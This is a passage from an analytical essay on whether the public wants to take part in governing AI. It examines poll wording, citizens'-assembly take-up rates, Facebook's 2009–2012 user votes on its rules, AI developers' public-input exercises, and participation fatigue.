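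Who Decides, a nonprofit, sponsored the poll. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, launched the group the day before Gold's article appeared. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the group had raised $10 million and hoped to reach $30 million before 2028. Bores co-wrote New York's safety law for the most advanced AI models, then lost a race for Congress in which a political fund partly financed by OpenAI's president spent more than $7.6 million against him. He now wants the AI advocacy groups that Democrats already trust to agree on a shared minimum agenda, and a poll in which voters demand a say is useful to that campaign.

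The sponsor's interest is a reason to look closely at the wording, though it doesn't make the result wrong. Bores himself told Gioino that most voters have ready answers on issues such as Medicare, but that on AI even the questions are "up for grabs". If he is right, answers about AI will depend more than usual on how pollsters phrase the question.

### The public or billionaires

A voter who picks the public over billionaires to steer AI has said that she doesn't want billionaires in charge. If those were her only options, she might have preferred Congress, independent experts or a citizens' assembly to either.

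The word "billionaires" probably affected the answers too. Common Dreams quotes the head of Data for Progress, a polling firm, as saying that effective populist messaging has to call out "Big Tech and the billionaires behind it". Campaigners recommend the word because it makes people angry, so it is a bad choice for measuring what people would calmly prefer. Voters might have been less united if the alternative had been "the engineers who build the systems".

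Distrust of companies could by itself produce a large majority for "the public". *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a July 2023 survey in which 82 percent of American voters agreed that technology executives cannot be trusted to regulate their own industry. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39 percent of American adults said in late September that neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI. Someone who distrusts the companies and both parties has few options left except "the public", much as respondents on Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's scale could express distrust of politicians only by moving towards "the people".

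The nurse would choose the public over billionaires without hesitation. If a pollster instead asked whether she would give up next Saturday to discuss how chatbots should answer political questions, she would have to think about her shifts, her children and whether anybody would listen. Her answer to this second question would give some evidence of her willingness to take part, which her first answer barely does.

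### How far wording moves the answers

Polls on the pace of AI show how much difference a few words can make. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls in which between 55 and 77 percent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The lowest and highest figures came from polls only about a week apart:

| | CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Quinnipiac, 24–27 September |
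|---|---|---|
| Stop development | 12% | 30% |
| Slow down | 43% | 47% |
| Keep the current pace | 37% | 14% |
| Speed up | 7% | 5% |

CBS asked what AI companies should do about the speed of research and development. Quinnipiac asked a similar question but added "until their safety can be evaluated" to the options for stopping and slowing down. The extra words gave respondents a reason to choose those options and made the slowdown sound temporary. News in the week between the two polls may explain some of the difference in results, but the difference is far too large to be sampling error.

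Support for a public say in AI could depend on the wording of the survey question. Many people would presumably agree that ordinary citizens should help set the rules "so that AI works for everyone", but fewer might agree if the question added that helping would take several weekends.

Some pollsters attach the argument to the option they expect people to reject. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* describes a question from Blue Rose Research that did this. Respondents chose between government help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for technology companies to keep America ahead, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs in the US". Nearly 60 percent chose help for workers, which is surprisingly low given how the second option was worded.

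Calls for a say in "AI" are also hard to interpret because the term covers both tools that people like and tools that they dislike. *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023), a review of mainly British evidence, cites a survey in which nine in ten people thought using AI to detect cancer risk was beneficial, while 55 percent were concerned about virtual healthcare assistants. Someone who says she wants a say in "AI" could be thinking of either use, or of something else.

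### Questions about policy, urgency and influence

Even well-worded questions can measure different things, as four American polls from the first half of 2026 show. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about the government's record on AI. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll that asked how urgent regulation was. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) covers people's sense of their own influence. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll that asked voters for their top issues.

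| Question, paraphrased | Answer |
|---|---|
| Has the government done enough to regulate AI? | 65% said too little |
| How urgent is it for the government to address AI regulation? | 77% said extremely or very urgent |
| To what extent do you feel you have a say in how companies and government develop and regulate AI? | 78% said not much or not at all |
| What are your top two issues? | 6% named AI |

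The second and fourth answers differ sharply, even though both polls covered registered voters and took place at almost the same time. Voters can call any number of things urgent, but they can have only two top issues. So 77 percent would welcome government action, while 6 percent would put it ahead of nearly everything else.

Bores told Gioino that 80 percent of Americans want more regulation of AI. Gioino points out that independent polls put the figure somewhat lower, such as Annenberg's 65 percent. Either number would be a clear majority for regulation, but regulation is work that other people do. A respondent who says the government has done too little is asking officials to do more.

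None of these four questions mentioned the respondent's own time, and neither did the questions about pace that Hendrix collected. The closest to a direct question is still the kind that Neblo and colleagues and Webb asked about sessions with politicians. Those surveys date from 2006 and 2011 and weren't about AI, so they don't show how many people would want to take part in a consultation on chatbot rules.

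A good survey on AI would describe a particular session, including its length and who would read the results, and ask people whether they would attend. The researchers could tell a random half of respondents that the developer had promised to publish a reply to every recommendation. They could also offer some of the people who said yes a place in a real session, as Neblo and colleagues did, to see how many came.

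### Control over one's own AI and over everyone's

Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives* reports that a majority of Americans feel they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. This does not necessarily mean they wish to take part in steering AI, because people can want control over its use in their own lives without wanting to influence the rules for anybody else.

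A man whose bank uses AI to assess his loan application could get more control if the bank let him ask for a human decision. He may be happy with that, and he doesn't need to help decide how banks should treat other applicants. With a chatbot, an off switch or a better settings page might be enough.

*Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, a July 2026 essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, compares feeling in control of AI to being in the driver's seat. Some Formula 1 drivers have complained this season that AI now helps determine how their engines deploy power at critical moments. A driver with this complaint could want a manual override, which would give her back control of her own car. She could also want a change in the sport's technical rules, but that would affect every team, and she would have to persuade other people to accept it.

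Verasight's question is more relevant to collective decisions because it is about the rules. Of its 1,000 respondents, 49 percent felt they had no say at all in how companies and government develop and regulate AI, 30 percent felt they did not have much, and 7 percent felt they had very much of a say. These answers do not show how much influence respondents wanted. Someone might feel they have no say in how engineers design bridges and be content with that.

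The question also combined companies with government, so a voter who feels Congress listens to her but OpenAI doesn't would have to give one answer for both. Some of the 21 percent who felt they had at least some say may have been thinking about the settings on their own chatbots.

There is better evidence that people want users as a group to have influence. Dreksler and colleagues describe an August 2023 survey in which a majority of Americans thought end users should play a moderate or major role in setting ethical standards for AI. Majorities said the same about companies, government agencies and universities, so respondents were not asking for users to set the standards alone. They could also favor a role for users without wanting to take part themselves.

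Field Reid and colleagues conclude that people want a meaningful say over decisions that affect their everyday lives. They reviewed 14 representative surveys, nine deliberative processes, six interview or focus-group studies and one project in which members of the public helped with the research. The people in the deliberative processes chose to take part, so they probably valued a say more than most. The review also found that people want to be able to challenge decisions made with AI, but this is a right to object, which requires effort only when something goes wrong.

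People who feel excluded may want to be included, or they may have given up. *UK Compass*, a British study based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, quotes Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire, who said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." An invitation to take part might persuade her that AI is for her too, but she could equally suspect that the decisions had already been made.

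### What happened to salience in September 2026

AI has usually ranked low when pollsters have asked Americans to compare it with other issues. In Axios' *Poll* (2023), regulating the use of AI came 11th of 15 priorities; 27 percent called it a top priority and another 33 percent called it important but less so. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues early in 2026, although it was rising faster than any other. In the poll for Who Decides, it came last of 13.

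These ranks do not form a trend, because each depends on what else is on the list. If the 13 issues in the September poll were the biggest in the country, AI could have come last among them and still ranked above most of the 39 on Blue Rose's list. An issue can also become much more important to people and still rank below the cost of living.

There was good reason to expect a jump in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive called for a more moderate pace of development. Bores told Gioino that 16 members of Congress had contacted him in the week after Coxon's resignation.

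The public's reaction is harder to measure. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after the warnings. In the United States, 59 percent of registered voters told Fox News in January that the use of AI was moving too quickly, and 71 percent told The Economist and YouGov in early October that AI was advancing too quickly. Concern may well have grown by several points, but the two polls asked different questions, and wording alone may have produced a gap of more than 12 points between CBS and Quinnipiac.

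More worry about AI would not necessarily mean more salience either, since voters can become just as anxious about their rent. The 6 percent that Jain reports was measured from 29 May to 3 June, before the warnings, so it is a useful baseline. The poll for Who Decides can't be used to measure the change from that baseline, because it used a different list. Some of its respondents may also have answered before Coxon resigned.

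### Whether concern goes with willingness to act

In Jain's poll of 3,008 voters, expecting AI to cause human extinction also seems to have made little difference to whether people ranked AI among their top two issues. Twenty-seven percent of voters thought extinction was likely, and 25 percent thought so but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2 points, so roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two, compared with between 5 and 6 percent of everyone else. These estimates are rough because the published percentages are rounded.

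Some respondents may have called extinction "likely" to express general unease, without believing it. People who meant it literally would surely behave differently.

People may also expect AI to harm others more than themselves. Dreksler and colleagues cite a May 2023 survey in which 64 percent of British adults expected robotics and AI to destroy more jobs than they created, but only 14 percent worried about their current job. This gap may be shrinking, since the share of British adults who were fairly or very worried that automation would take over their type of work within their lifetime rose from 18 percent in 2019 to 28 percent by early 2025. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, found a smaller gap on a broader question. Forty percent expected AI to be bad for society and 31 percent expected it to be bad for them personally, according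 to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026).

A third explanation is that people feel powerless. As with the pothole reports Sjoberg and colleagues studied, voters who see no chance of having an effect have no reason to spend an evening on AI, however much is at stake. Many of the 78 percent in Verasight's poll who felt they had little or no say may be in that position.

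People who feel powerless might take part in steering AI if a developer showed that it acted on what they said, but people who think AI is somebody else's problem probably wouldn't, at least until AI affected their own work or neighborhood.

Concern may turn into action most easily over local decisions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21 percent supported them. A resident who expects noise and higher electricity bills has a specific reason to attend a council meeting, and can see afterwards whether the council approved the data centre. The survey didn't measure how many opponents would attend.

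Some people have already protested. One group gathered outside OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco on 29 September, and another marched through central London on 21 November to call for better AI safety. In a June essay, Bores (2026) argued that "the only answer to organized money is organized people" and called for many more people to join in through a volunteer campaign on the ground.

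Campaigning and deliberating appeal to different people, though. Marchers already know what they want and hope to win it, while members of a citizens' assembly have to listen to people who disagree and may have to compromise. Some committed campaigners would enjoy that, but others would think their time better spent campaigning.

Low salience also does not necessarily mean that people are unwilling to take part. Neblo and colleagues' respondents were willing to discuss immigration although few considered it the country's biggest problem, so people might still respond well to a specific invitation to discuss AI, even though it came last in the September poll. Low salience is a bigger obstacle to processes that depend on people noticing a consultation and joining it without being asked.

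### What polling and workshops show about the role people want

The Health Foundation's *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026) combines nationally representative polling in the United Kingdom with workshops in which members of the public discussed how to regulate AI in health care. The polling can estimate how common an opinion is across the country, while the workshops can bring out people's reasons for it and the conditions they attach to it.

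Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* (2026) describes three workshops in which 78 people took part in March and April 2026, online and in person in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. Accuracy was the participants' highest priority. They generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be with enough time in a real-world setting, a demanding standard in a busy hospital.

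People in the workshops valued speed because it could shorten waiting times, but only once accuracy and human oversight were in place. They also accepted lighter rules for administrative tasks than for diagnosis. If a poll had asked the same people to choose between safety and speed, most would presumably have chosen safety. A regulator who saw only that result might have imposed the strict rules for diagnosis on administrative tasks too.

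However, 78 people are too few to show how common these views are. Even in a purely random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points. Discussion may also have changed participants' views, so their conclusions are better evidence of what people might think after considering the subject than of what the public thinks now.

Participants wanted professionals to do most of the continuing work. They wanted clinicians to oversee AI tools, somebody to monitor the tools continuously after deployment, regulators to step in if problems emerged, and clear accountability. Ipsos's list of main findings does not include a wish for patients to help write the rules or sit on a supervisory panel. This resembles the fire-alarm oversight that Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's citizens want, except that participants expected professionals to keep watch even when nobody had complained.

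The workshops were about priorities for regulation, so a wish for a permanent public role may not have come up. This doesn't mean participants were opposed to one, since they gave their own time to tell regulators what they wanted.

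## How many people take part when they are invited

The Ipsos workshops can't show how many people would have declined to come. Organisers of citizens' assemblies have better evidence because they can count how many people accept their invitations.

### From one in a hundred to nearly one in three

Most people invited to join assemblies and similar panels decline. *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (Jacquet, 2017) collects take-up rates from earlier research. The table lists some of these rates, with the number of invitations an organiser would need to send to find 100 people. At a rate of 3 percent, for example, the organiser would need about 3,330 invitations (100 ÷ 0.03).

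| Process | Take-up rate | Share of whom | Invitations for 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmericaSpeaks and CaliforniaSpeaks, two US initiatives | About 1% | The population the organisers targeted | 10,000 |
| Three Belgian panels | About 3% | People who got a phone call or letter | 3,330 |
| Assemblies on electoral reform in Ontario, the Netherlands and British Columbia | 5.7% to 7.4% | People who got a letter | 1,350 to 1,750 |
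| British citizens' juries | Usually 20% | Not stated | 500 |
| Australian Citizens' Parliament | About 30% | Not stated | 330 |

This range is partly due to how organisers calculate the rate. Some divide the number of participants by the number of letters they sent, while others divide it by the number of people they reached by phone or who had already answered a survey. Organisers also differ in whether they count people who agree to take part or only those who turn up.

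Jacquet defines the Belgian rates as the share of contacted people who showed up, but the 3 percent for a climate change panel in the Belgian province of Luxembourg is the share who volunteered. The organisers sent 2,500 letters and got 75 volunteers. They put together a mixed group from these volunteers, and 45 people, or 1.8 percent of those contacted, took part. At that rate, an organiser who wanted 100 participants would need to send about 5,600 letters, rather than the 3,330 needed at 3 percent.

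In the Belgian municipality of Grez-Doiceau, volunteers phoned 115 randomly chosen numbers to invite people to a weekend event on the area's future. Only 3 of the 47 participants came because of these calls. The other 44 had heard about it through friends, family or advertisements.

An organiser can fill an assembly even if only 1 percent of the people invited take part, because sending 10,000 letters costs little compared with hotels, childcare and staff for several weekends. But the organiser learns almost nothing about why the other 99 percent stayed away.

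Low attendance is also common in bodies with power. Kübler and Rochat, in *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies*, studied three communities in the Swiss canton of Glarus, where the highest local authority is an assembly that any citizen aged 16 or older can attend and vote in. The assembly makes local laws and approves the budget. On average, 4 to 5 percent of citizens attend.

Over several years, however, many more people take part. In a 2020 survey, just over half of respondents in these communities said they had attended at least once in the previous five years. That figure is certainly too high for the whole population, because 13 percent said they always or almost always attended, about three times the actual turnout. Only 30 percent of the people who received the survey answered it. But even if none of the others had ever attended, about 16 percent of citizens would have been at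 least once, still three or four times the share at a typical meeting.

### Six reasons for saying no

Jacquet interviewed 34 people who had turned down one of the three Belgian panels. He identified six reasons, and a person could have several. The reasons can be grouped as lack of time, futility, self-doubt and dislike.

| Reason for declining | Type | Interviews in which it came up |
|---|---|---|
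| Prefers to spend the time on family or work | Lack of time | More than ten |
| Has something else on that day | Lack of time | More than ten |
| Thinks the panel will have no effect | Futility | More than ten |
| Thinks politicians never listen to anyone | Futility | Fewer than ten |
| Does not feel competent | Self-doubt | Fewer than ten |
| Dislikes groups or speaking in public | Dislike | Fewer than ten |

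The first reason to do with time was a clash, such as a wedding, a weekend class or a relative in hospital. Some people with a clash were very disappointed to miss the panel, and another date might have suited them. Others admitted that the clash had given them an easy excuse. The second reason was that people preferred to spend the time on something else. A 25-year-old business owner said he would rather be running his business, and a mother of three, whose husband worked freelance and barely saw her during the week, kept weekends for her family. Changing the date would not have persuaded either of them. They are the closest in these interviews to the citizens Hibbing and Theiss-Morse describe.

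Self-doubt often depended on the subject. A construction worker would have given his opinion on a new roundabout, but not on how to organise social security. A 28-year-old woman imagined something like a session of parliament, full of words that people like her wouldn't understand. Invitations to discuss AI could easily cause the same self-doubt. In *Addressing Self-Exclusion in Upscaled Mini-Publics*, a study of the European panels at the Conference on the Future of Europe, Ballangé (2025) argues that large panels often amplify inequalities of education, gender and social background, especially when the subject is complex.

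People who disliked meetings did not necessarily dislike politics. One retired man had said something he thought was stupid at a local meeting, and the audience had mocked him. A woman recovering from depression after a bereavement couldn't bear strangers looking at her, but she often signed petitions online. She might happily vote from home on proposed rules for a chatbot, but improving the discussion itself would not have brought her to the panel.

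Of the reasons people gave for declining, futility is the most relevant to the view that people would take part if it made a difference. A 49-year-old businessman searched the internet to find out what power the national panel had, found none and stayed at home. According to Jacquet, none of the people who declined for this reason expected to influence policy directly, but they worried that the discussion would not reach anyone outside the panel.

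Others distrusted the whole idea of consultation. A 64-year-old man thought that politicians consult people so they can pretend to listen. He had turned down the panel in Grez-Doiceau, which residents had organised without the government. Interviewees who felt this way did not distinguish that panel from the one the province ran. If an AI company hires an independent organiser to win people's trust, the people who trust the company least may not notice that the organiser is independent.

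These interviews can't show how common each reason is in the population, because Jacquet chose interviewees to get a variety of views. None of the three panels offered payment in its invitation, although all covered travel, food, hotels and childcare. Some people who gave work as their reason for declining might have accepted if the organisers had offered to pay them for the day.

### What organisers can change

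In autumn 2023, Austria's government held nine one-day assemblies on the lessons of the Covid-19 pandemic. *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with the invitations, in which the national statistics office sent each of 14,999 people one of three letters, chosen at random. The usual letter asked for people's ideas and solutions. Another asked for their experiences and problems. The third stressed that people see things differently and that it was important to hear from those who had rarely been heard.

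About 17 percent more people accepted the third letter than the usual one, while asking for experiences made little difference. The increase is relative, so if 4 in 100 people accepted the usual letter, fewer than 5 in 100 would accept the third. But changing the letter cost nothing, and the result suggests that a few people decline because they think they need to have a solution already.

Bechtold and colleagues report that the new letter did not raise acceptance among people who had left school without the certificate required for university. But their analysis appears to compare these people with everyone who got the usual letter, including better-educated people, who accept more often anyway. A rough correction using their other results suggests that the new letter raised acceptance a little among people both with and without the certificate.

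The people who came to the Austrian assemblies also believed more strongly than other Austrians that they control what happens in their own lives. They scored 3.95 on average, compared with 3.50 in a survey of the wider population. Quotas for age and gender would miss this difference. Participants who received the third letter scored slightly lower than those who received the usual one, so better wording may bring in a few more people who doubt their own influence.

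Kübler and Rochat tested the design of the meeting instead of the letter. In an experiment like Lundgren and Tallberg's, 2,561 respondents in Glarus chose between pairs of imaginary local assemblies that differed in agenda, length, timing, atmosphere and who else would attend.

People preferred assemblies that would decide something important, such as a tax increase or a new local constitution, to one that would approve last year's accounts. They also preferred shorter meetings and weekday evenings to weekends. They liked going with friends or family, but going with colleagues put them off. They preferred a lively debate that ended in agreement to an open dispute or no debate. People who were unlikely to attend assemblies particularly disliked going alone, and were keener to go if there would be drinks and snacks afterwards.

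Because everyone had to pick one of two meetings, the results show what makes a meeting more attractive, not how many people would go. They do support the idea that people want their time to count. Kübler and Rochat also summarise an experiment on participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend public money. People were more interested in taking part when the budget was larger and the decision more binding. Yet other researchers found that citizens in Finland and Germany preferred discussions of this kind to be advisory. The findings may differ because people want a meeting to matter if they might give up their own weekend for it, but may be nervous about giving power to an assembly of strangers.

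Payment has had mixed effects. The fees that Webb and Neblo's team mentioned made people more willing to attend, but the offer of a gift, usually a voucher in Switzerland, made people in Glarus less willing. Kübler and Rochat suggest that people there see attendance as a civic duty and don't like to mix it with material rewards. Few people would feel such a duty to help a company write its rules, so payment is less likely to backfire for an AI developer.

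### Facebook's votes on its own rules

Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook let all its users vote on its rules. These votes are the largest test so far of whether people will help govern a technology company.

The votes came out of a protest in February 2009, when users objected to new terms that let Facebook keep using their information after they had left. The company backed down, and Facebook (2009) announced that users could comment and vote on the documents that governed the site. The company kept control of decisions about its products.

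According to *A Democracy called Facebook?* by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, Facebook put a proposed change to a vote if more than 7,000 users commented on it. The result was binding only if at least 30 percent of active users voted, meaning those who had logged in during the previous thirty days. Facebook made twelve proposals. The first went straight to a vote, and only two of the other eleven attracted enough comments.

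| Vote | Votes cast | Users | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | 200 million | 0.3% | 74% for the new rules |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | More than 900 million | 0.04% | 87% for keeping the old rules |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | More than 1 billion | 0.07% | 88% for keeping the old rules |

The 2009 result would have needed about 60 million votes to be binding. Facebook adopted the new rules anyway, in line with the majority (Ortutay, 2009, *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*). It had advertised the vote across the site in several languages, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. Its general counsel talked of lowering the threshold, but it was still 30 percent in 2012.

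Campaigners forced Facebook's June 2012 vote on its new privacy policy. EPIC's *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012) reports that the policy drew 10,500 comments in English, and that a group called Europe v. Facebook generated 30,000 on the German version. Most voters then rejected the changes. Benton's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* reproduces the company's reply that too few people had voted and that it would adopt the changes.

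Sources disagree about how well users knew about that vote. Schaeffer, who called it a farce, wrote that Facebook notified only the 2 million people who followed its page on site governance. In Computerwoche's *User vote on Facebook privacy policies hasn't stemmed criticism*, the company says it displayed nearly a billion notices, while Max Schrems, who led the German-language campaign, complains that it "hid the polling center". If Schaeffer was right, the number of votes equaled 17 percent of the people notified, far more than 0.04 percent. But people who weren't notified could vote too, and many voters probably heard about it from campaigners.

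In November 2012, Facebook proposed to end the votes. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, Schrage (2012), a vice president at the company, explained that Facebook had grown to more than a billion users and, as a listed company, now answered to regulators around the world. Schrage also argued that the 7,000-comment rule rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. That criticism is fair when thousands of people post much the same text, but Facebook could have changed the rule and kept the votes.

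Facebook's own rules required it to let users vote on a proposal to end user voting. This time it emailed more than a billion people about the vote, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*. Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, reported that 668,872 people voted, that 589,141 of them wanted to keep the existing rules, and that Facebook would adopt the new ones that day.

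Not all of the emails and notifications reached people in time. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments on the final vote and found many complaints about poor notice. One user found the notification in an "other messages" folder after the vote. Still, about twice as many people voted as in June. Better notice than in June may have helped, but the subject of the vote could also explain the rise, since some people who had ignored a privacy policy would object to losing their vote.

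Even with perfect notice, users would have had little reason to vote. The December result would have been binding only with about 300 million votes, some 450 times as many as Facebook got. The formula that Sjoberg and colleagues used for pothole reports includes the chance of having an effect, which for a Facebook voter was practically zero. After all three votes, the company did what it had proposed.

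Lack of time is a poor explanation for the low turnout. Voting took minutes and the Belgian climate panel took three weekends, yet the panel's take-up rate was more than 25 times as high, even counting only the people who attended. The panel's invitation was a personal letter, which is harder to miss than an email from a social network. A member of a 45-person panel also has more reason to expect to be heard than one of a billion users.

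### Public input on AI models

AI developers have not copied Facebook's system. When they consult the public on how their models should behave, they usually recruit a limited number of people and treat the results as advice. Academics and nonprofits have run similar exercises.

| Exercise | How organisers found people | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic) | Through a survey company | Voted online on rules for a chatbot and proposed new ones |
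| Collective alignment, 2025 (OpenAI) | Recruited people in many countries | Ranked a model's possible answers to sensitive questions |
| Community forums on AI (Meta) | Recruited samples of national populations | Discussed the subject online in small groups, with access to experts |
| US Public Assembly on High Risk AI | Random selection from US adults | Heard experts and deliberated over eight days |
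| Recursive Public (OpenAI grant) | Word of mouth, newsletters and social media | Voted online on statements about AI governance and added their own |

Anthropic's exercise has the clearest link to a commercial system. The company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to turn the statements that Americans supported most widely into a constitution, and trained an experimental model on it. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its commercial models. In 2025, OpenAI compared people's rankings with its Model Spec. Where the two differed, it changed some of the spec's wording and left other parts alone.

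Neither company's exercise shows much about how many people want to take part. People who sign up with survey companies, like those Neblo and colleagues invited, are probably more willing than most to do what researchers ask, and they usually get a small reward. A high response among them would show that they are willing to do a paid task at home, but they may not care what the task is about.

Meta, which owns Facebook, has moved from asking every user for a few minutes to asking a small sample of people to spend several hours in a forum. It held the forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using a method called Deliberative Polling, in which participants answer a survey, discuss the subject, and answer the survey again. Jacquet puts the usual take-up rate for Deliberative Polls at around 20 percent, and notes that they usually pay participants. The results of the forums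 are advisory, as the results of Facebook's votes turned out to be.

The US Public Assembly required the most of its 40 members. A university research team organised it, and Zhang describes no agency or company that had promised to act on what the members decided. People stayed for eight days without such a promise, which is some evidence that people will take part even without real power. But Zhang doesn't report how many people declined, so the 40 could be a large or a tiny share of those asked. Even after eight days on the subject, most members wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to determine who is accountable when an AI system causes harm.

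The organisers of Recursive Public make the strongest claim about demand. The project was one of ten that OpenAI funded in 2023 under a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. The think tank Chatham House ran it with the AI Objectives Institute and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese group that organises online consultations. In their report, *Recursive Public*, Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023) conclude that "a significant proportion of the general public" want to participate in AI governance. Their evidence is that they engaged more than 1,000 people without spending money on recruitment.

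The project had 1,067 people, with 528 in an international group, 327 in a youth group and 212 in Taiwan. Just over 700 people took part in the online consultations, and around 40 came to the project's only face-to-face meeting, in Taiwan.

We can't calculate this project's participation rate because nobody knows how many people saw the posts, emails and newsletters. The organisers used snowball recruitment, in which people who hear about a project pass it on to others. If the invitations reached 20,000 people, 700 participants would be 3.5 percent of them, about the same as in Belgium. If they reached 200,000, the rate would be 0.35 percent, about the same as in Facebook's first vote.

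The people they reached were also unusual. The newsletters included those of Effective Altruism London and the Aspen Institute's Rising Leaders, and the youth group came from a network at Chatham House. In the international group, 52 percent worked in or around AI, 52 percent were from the United Kingdom and about 65 percent were men. Devine and colleagues say their method aims to bring together the relevant voices, not a representative sample. That is a reasonable way to collect ideas, but it can't support a claim about the general public.

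The project shows that hundreds of people, including many who don't work in AI governance, will spend some time on it without pay, which is more than enough people for an assembly of 40. Devine and colleagues recommend connecting future discussions to outcomes that matter to participants, since theirs led only to a report for OpenAI. They therefore could not test whether a promise to act would have attracted more people.

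### Whether staying away shows what people want

Posner's objection that voters wouldn't need to be paid to attend a worthwhile day of discussion relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that how people spend their time shows what they value more reliably than what they tell pollsters. If 97 percent of Belgians decline an assembly and 99.9 percent of Facebook users don't vote, most of them presumably have something they would rather do.

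Supporters of participation reply that people can't accept an invitation they never received and needn't accept one they don't trust. The first point is true of AI. Almost nobody has been invited to help write a model specification, so almost nobody has declined. The second point applies to Facebook, whose users had good reason to expect the company to do as it liked, and to some of Jacquet's interviewees.

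Low attendance in Glarus is much harder for them to explain. Citizens there have a standing invitation to a body that makes binding decisions on their taxes, but more than 95 percent stay away from a typical meeting. Distrust doesn't seem to be the reason. On a scale from 0 to 10, people who never attended rated their trust in local government at 5.7, and those who always or almost always attended rated it at 5.9. Even when people are offered real power and trust their government reasonably well, most of them may not take part.

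Skipping an assembly shows only that someone preferred not to attend that evening. Kübler and Rochat report that even people who don't regularly attend value the assemblies highly. Someone who skips a meeting about road repairs, knowing that 400 of her neighbours will be there, may still want to be able to go when the subject is her own street. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse think most people want this: to have a say and take part when they choose.

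One way to test whether people value a right they rarely use is to threaten to take it away. In December 2012, Facebook proposed ending its users' right to vote, and fewer than one user in 1,500 voted to keep it. Posner could fairly cite this as evidence for his view, but it would be stronger evidence if users had believed they could win.

How many people take part also depends on the terms of the invitation. In the experiment with members of Congress, 65 percent agreed to a session in principle, but only 34 percent of those assigned to one showed up at the scheduled time. Jacquet had more success with people who had already turned down an invitation to an assembly. About 57 percent of those he approached agreed to an interview about politics, and the interviews lasted 45 minutes to two hours. Interviewees could choose the time and place, most stayed at home, and they had to talk to only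 one stranger.

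## Whether repeated requests to take part wear people out

People who accept one invitation to take part may still turn down later ones. Participation fatigue is a drop in the amount or quality of participation caused by earlier or too frequent requests. AI developers release new models and revise their rules several times a year, so a public process would have to keep working over repeated rounds.

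A fall in turnout doesn't prove fatigue. The keenest people usually join a new platform first, so average turnout can drop as the platform grows even if nobody gets tired of it. When the same people do take part less, there are at least three possible causes, each with its own remedy:

- Too many requests. People tire of the requests themselves, however short the task. Organisers should ask less often.
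- Too many choices at once. People run out of attention partway through a long list. Organisers should shorten the list.
- Requests that lead to nothing. People conclude that nobody reads their answers. Asking less often won't help unless somebody starts acting on the answers.

Suppose the company behind the nurse's chatbot sends her forty questions every month and never replies, and in June she stops answering. She might have stopped because the requests came too often, because they were too long, or because she never got a reply, and nobody can tell which from her case alone. Researchers would have to compare her with similar users who got the questions once a year, got only ten of them, or got a reply. Elections sometimes allow this kind of comparison, because their timing and ballot length vary between places for reasons that have little to do with the voters.

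### Too many choices at once

In *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, Augenblick and Nicholson (2016) compared voters who faced the same contest at different points on their ballots. Voters in places with more local issues had to make more decisions before reaching the contest, and they were more likely to skip it, vote for the status quo or pick the first candidate listed. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without this choice fatigue, abstentions would have been 8 percent lower, and 6 percent of the propositions they studied would have passed instead of failing.

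Fatigue would only partly show up in turnout figures, since a tired voter who picks the first name still counts as taking part. In a consultation on a model specification, the status quo is the developer's existing rule, so a company that put forty proposed changes to a vote could keep more of its own rules than users would have chosen if they weren't tired.

John Matsusaka's research on propositions in California and Texas, summarised in *Public Choice article on Ballot order's impact on direct democracy results* (2016), only partly supports the idea that long ballots tire voters. He found that propositions at the top of the ballot did no better than those at the bottom, which would be odd if voters tired as they went down the list. But approval was lower when the ballot contained more propositions. Some voters may decide to reject most of a long list before they start, although years with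 many propositions may also include more bad ones.

### Too many requests

Kostelka, Krejcova and colleagues (2023) conducted the largest study of election frequency, *Election Frequency and Voter Turnout*. They collected the dates of all significant elections and referendums in 22 European democracies between 1939 and 2019, and tested whether turnout in national legislative elections was lower when voters had recently voted in another election or referendum. The table gives estimates from *Appendices to the paper "Election Frequency and Voter Turnout"*.

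| When the earlier vote took place | Estimated change in turnout for each earlier vote |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 weeks before | −2.6 points |
| 5 weeks to 6 months before | −2.2 points |
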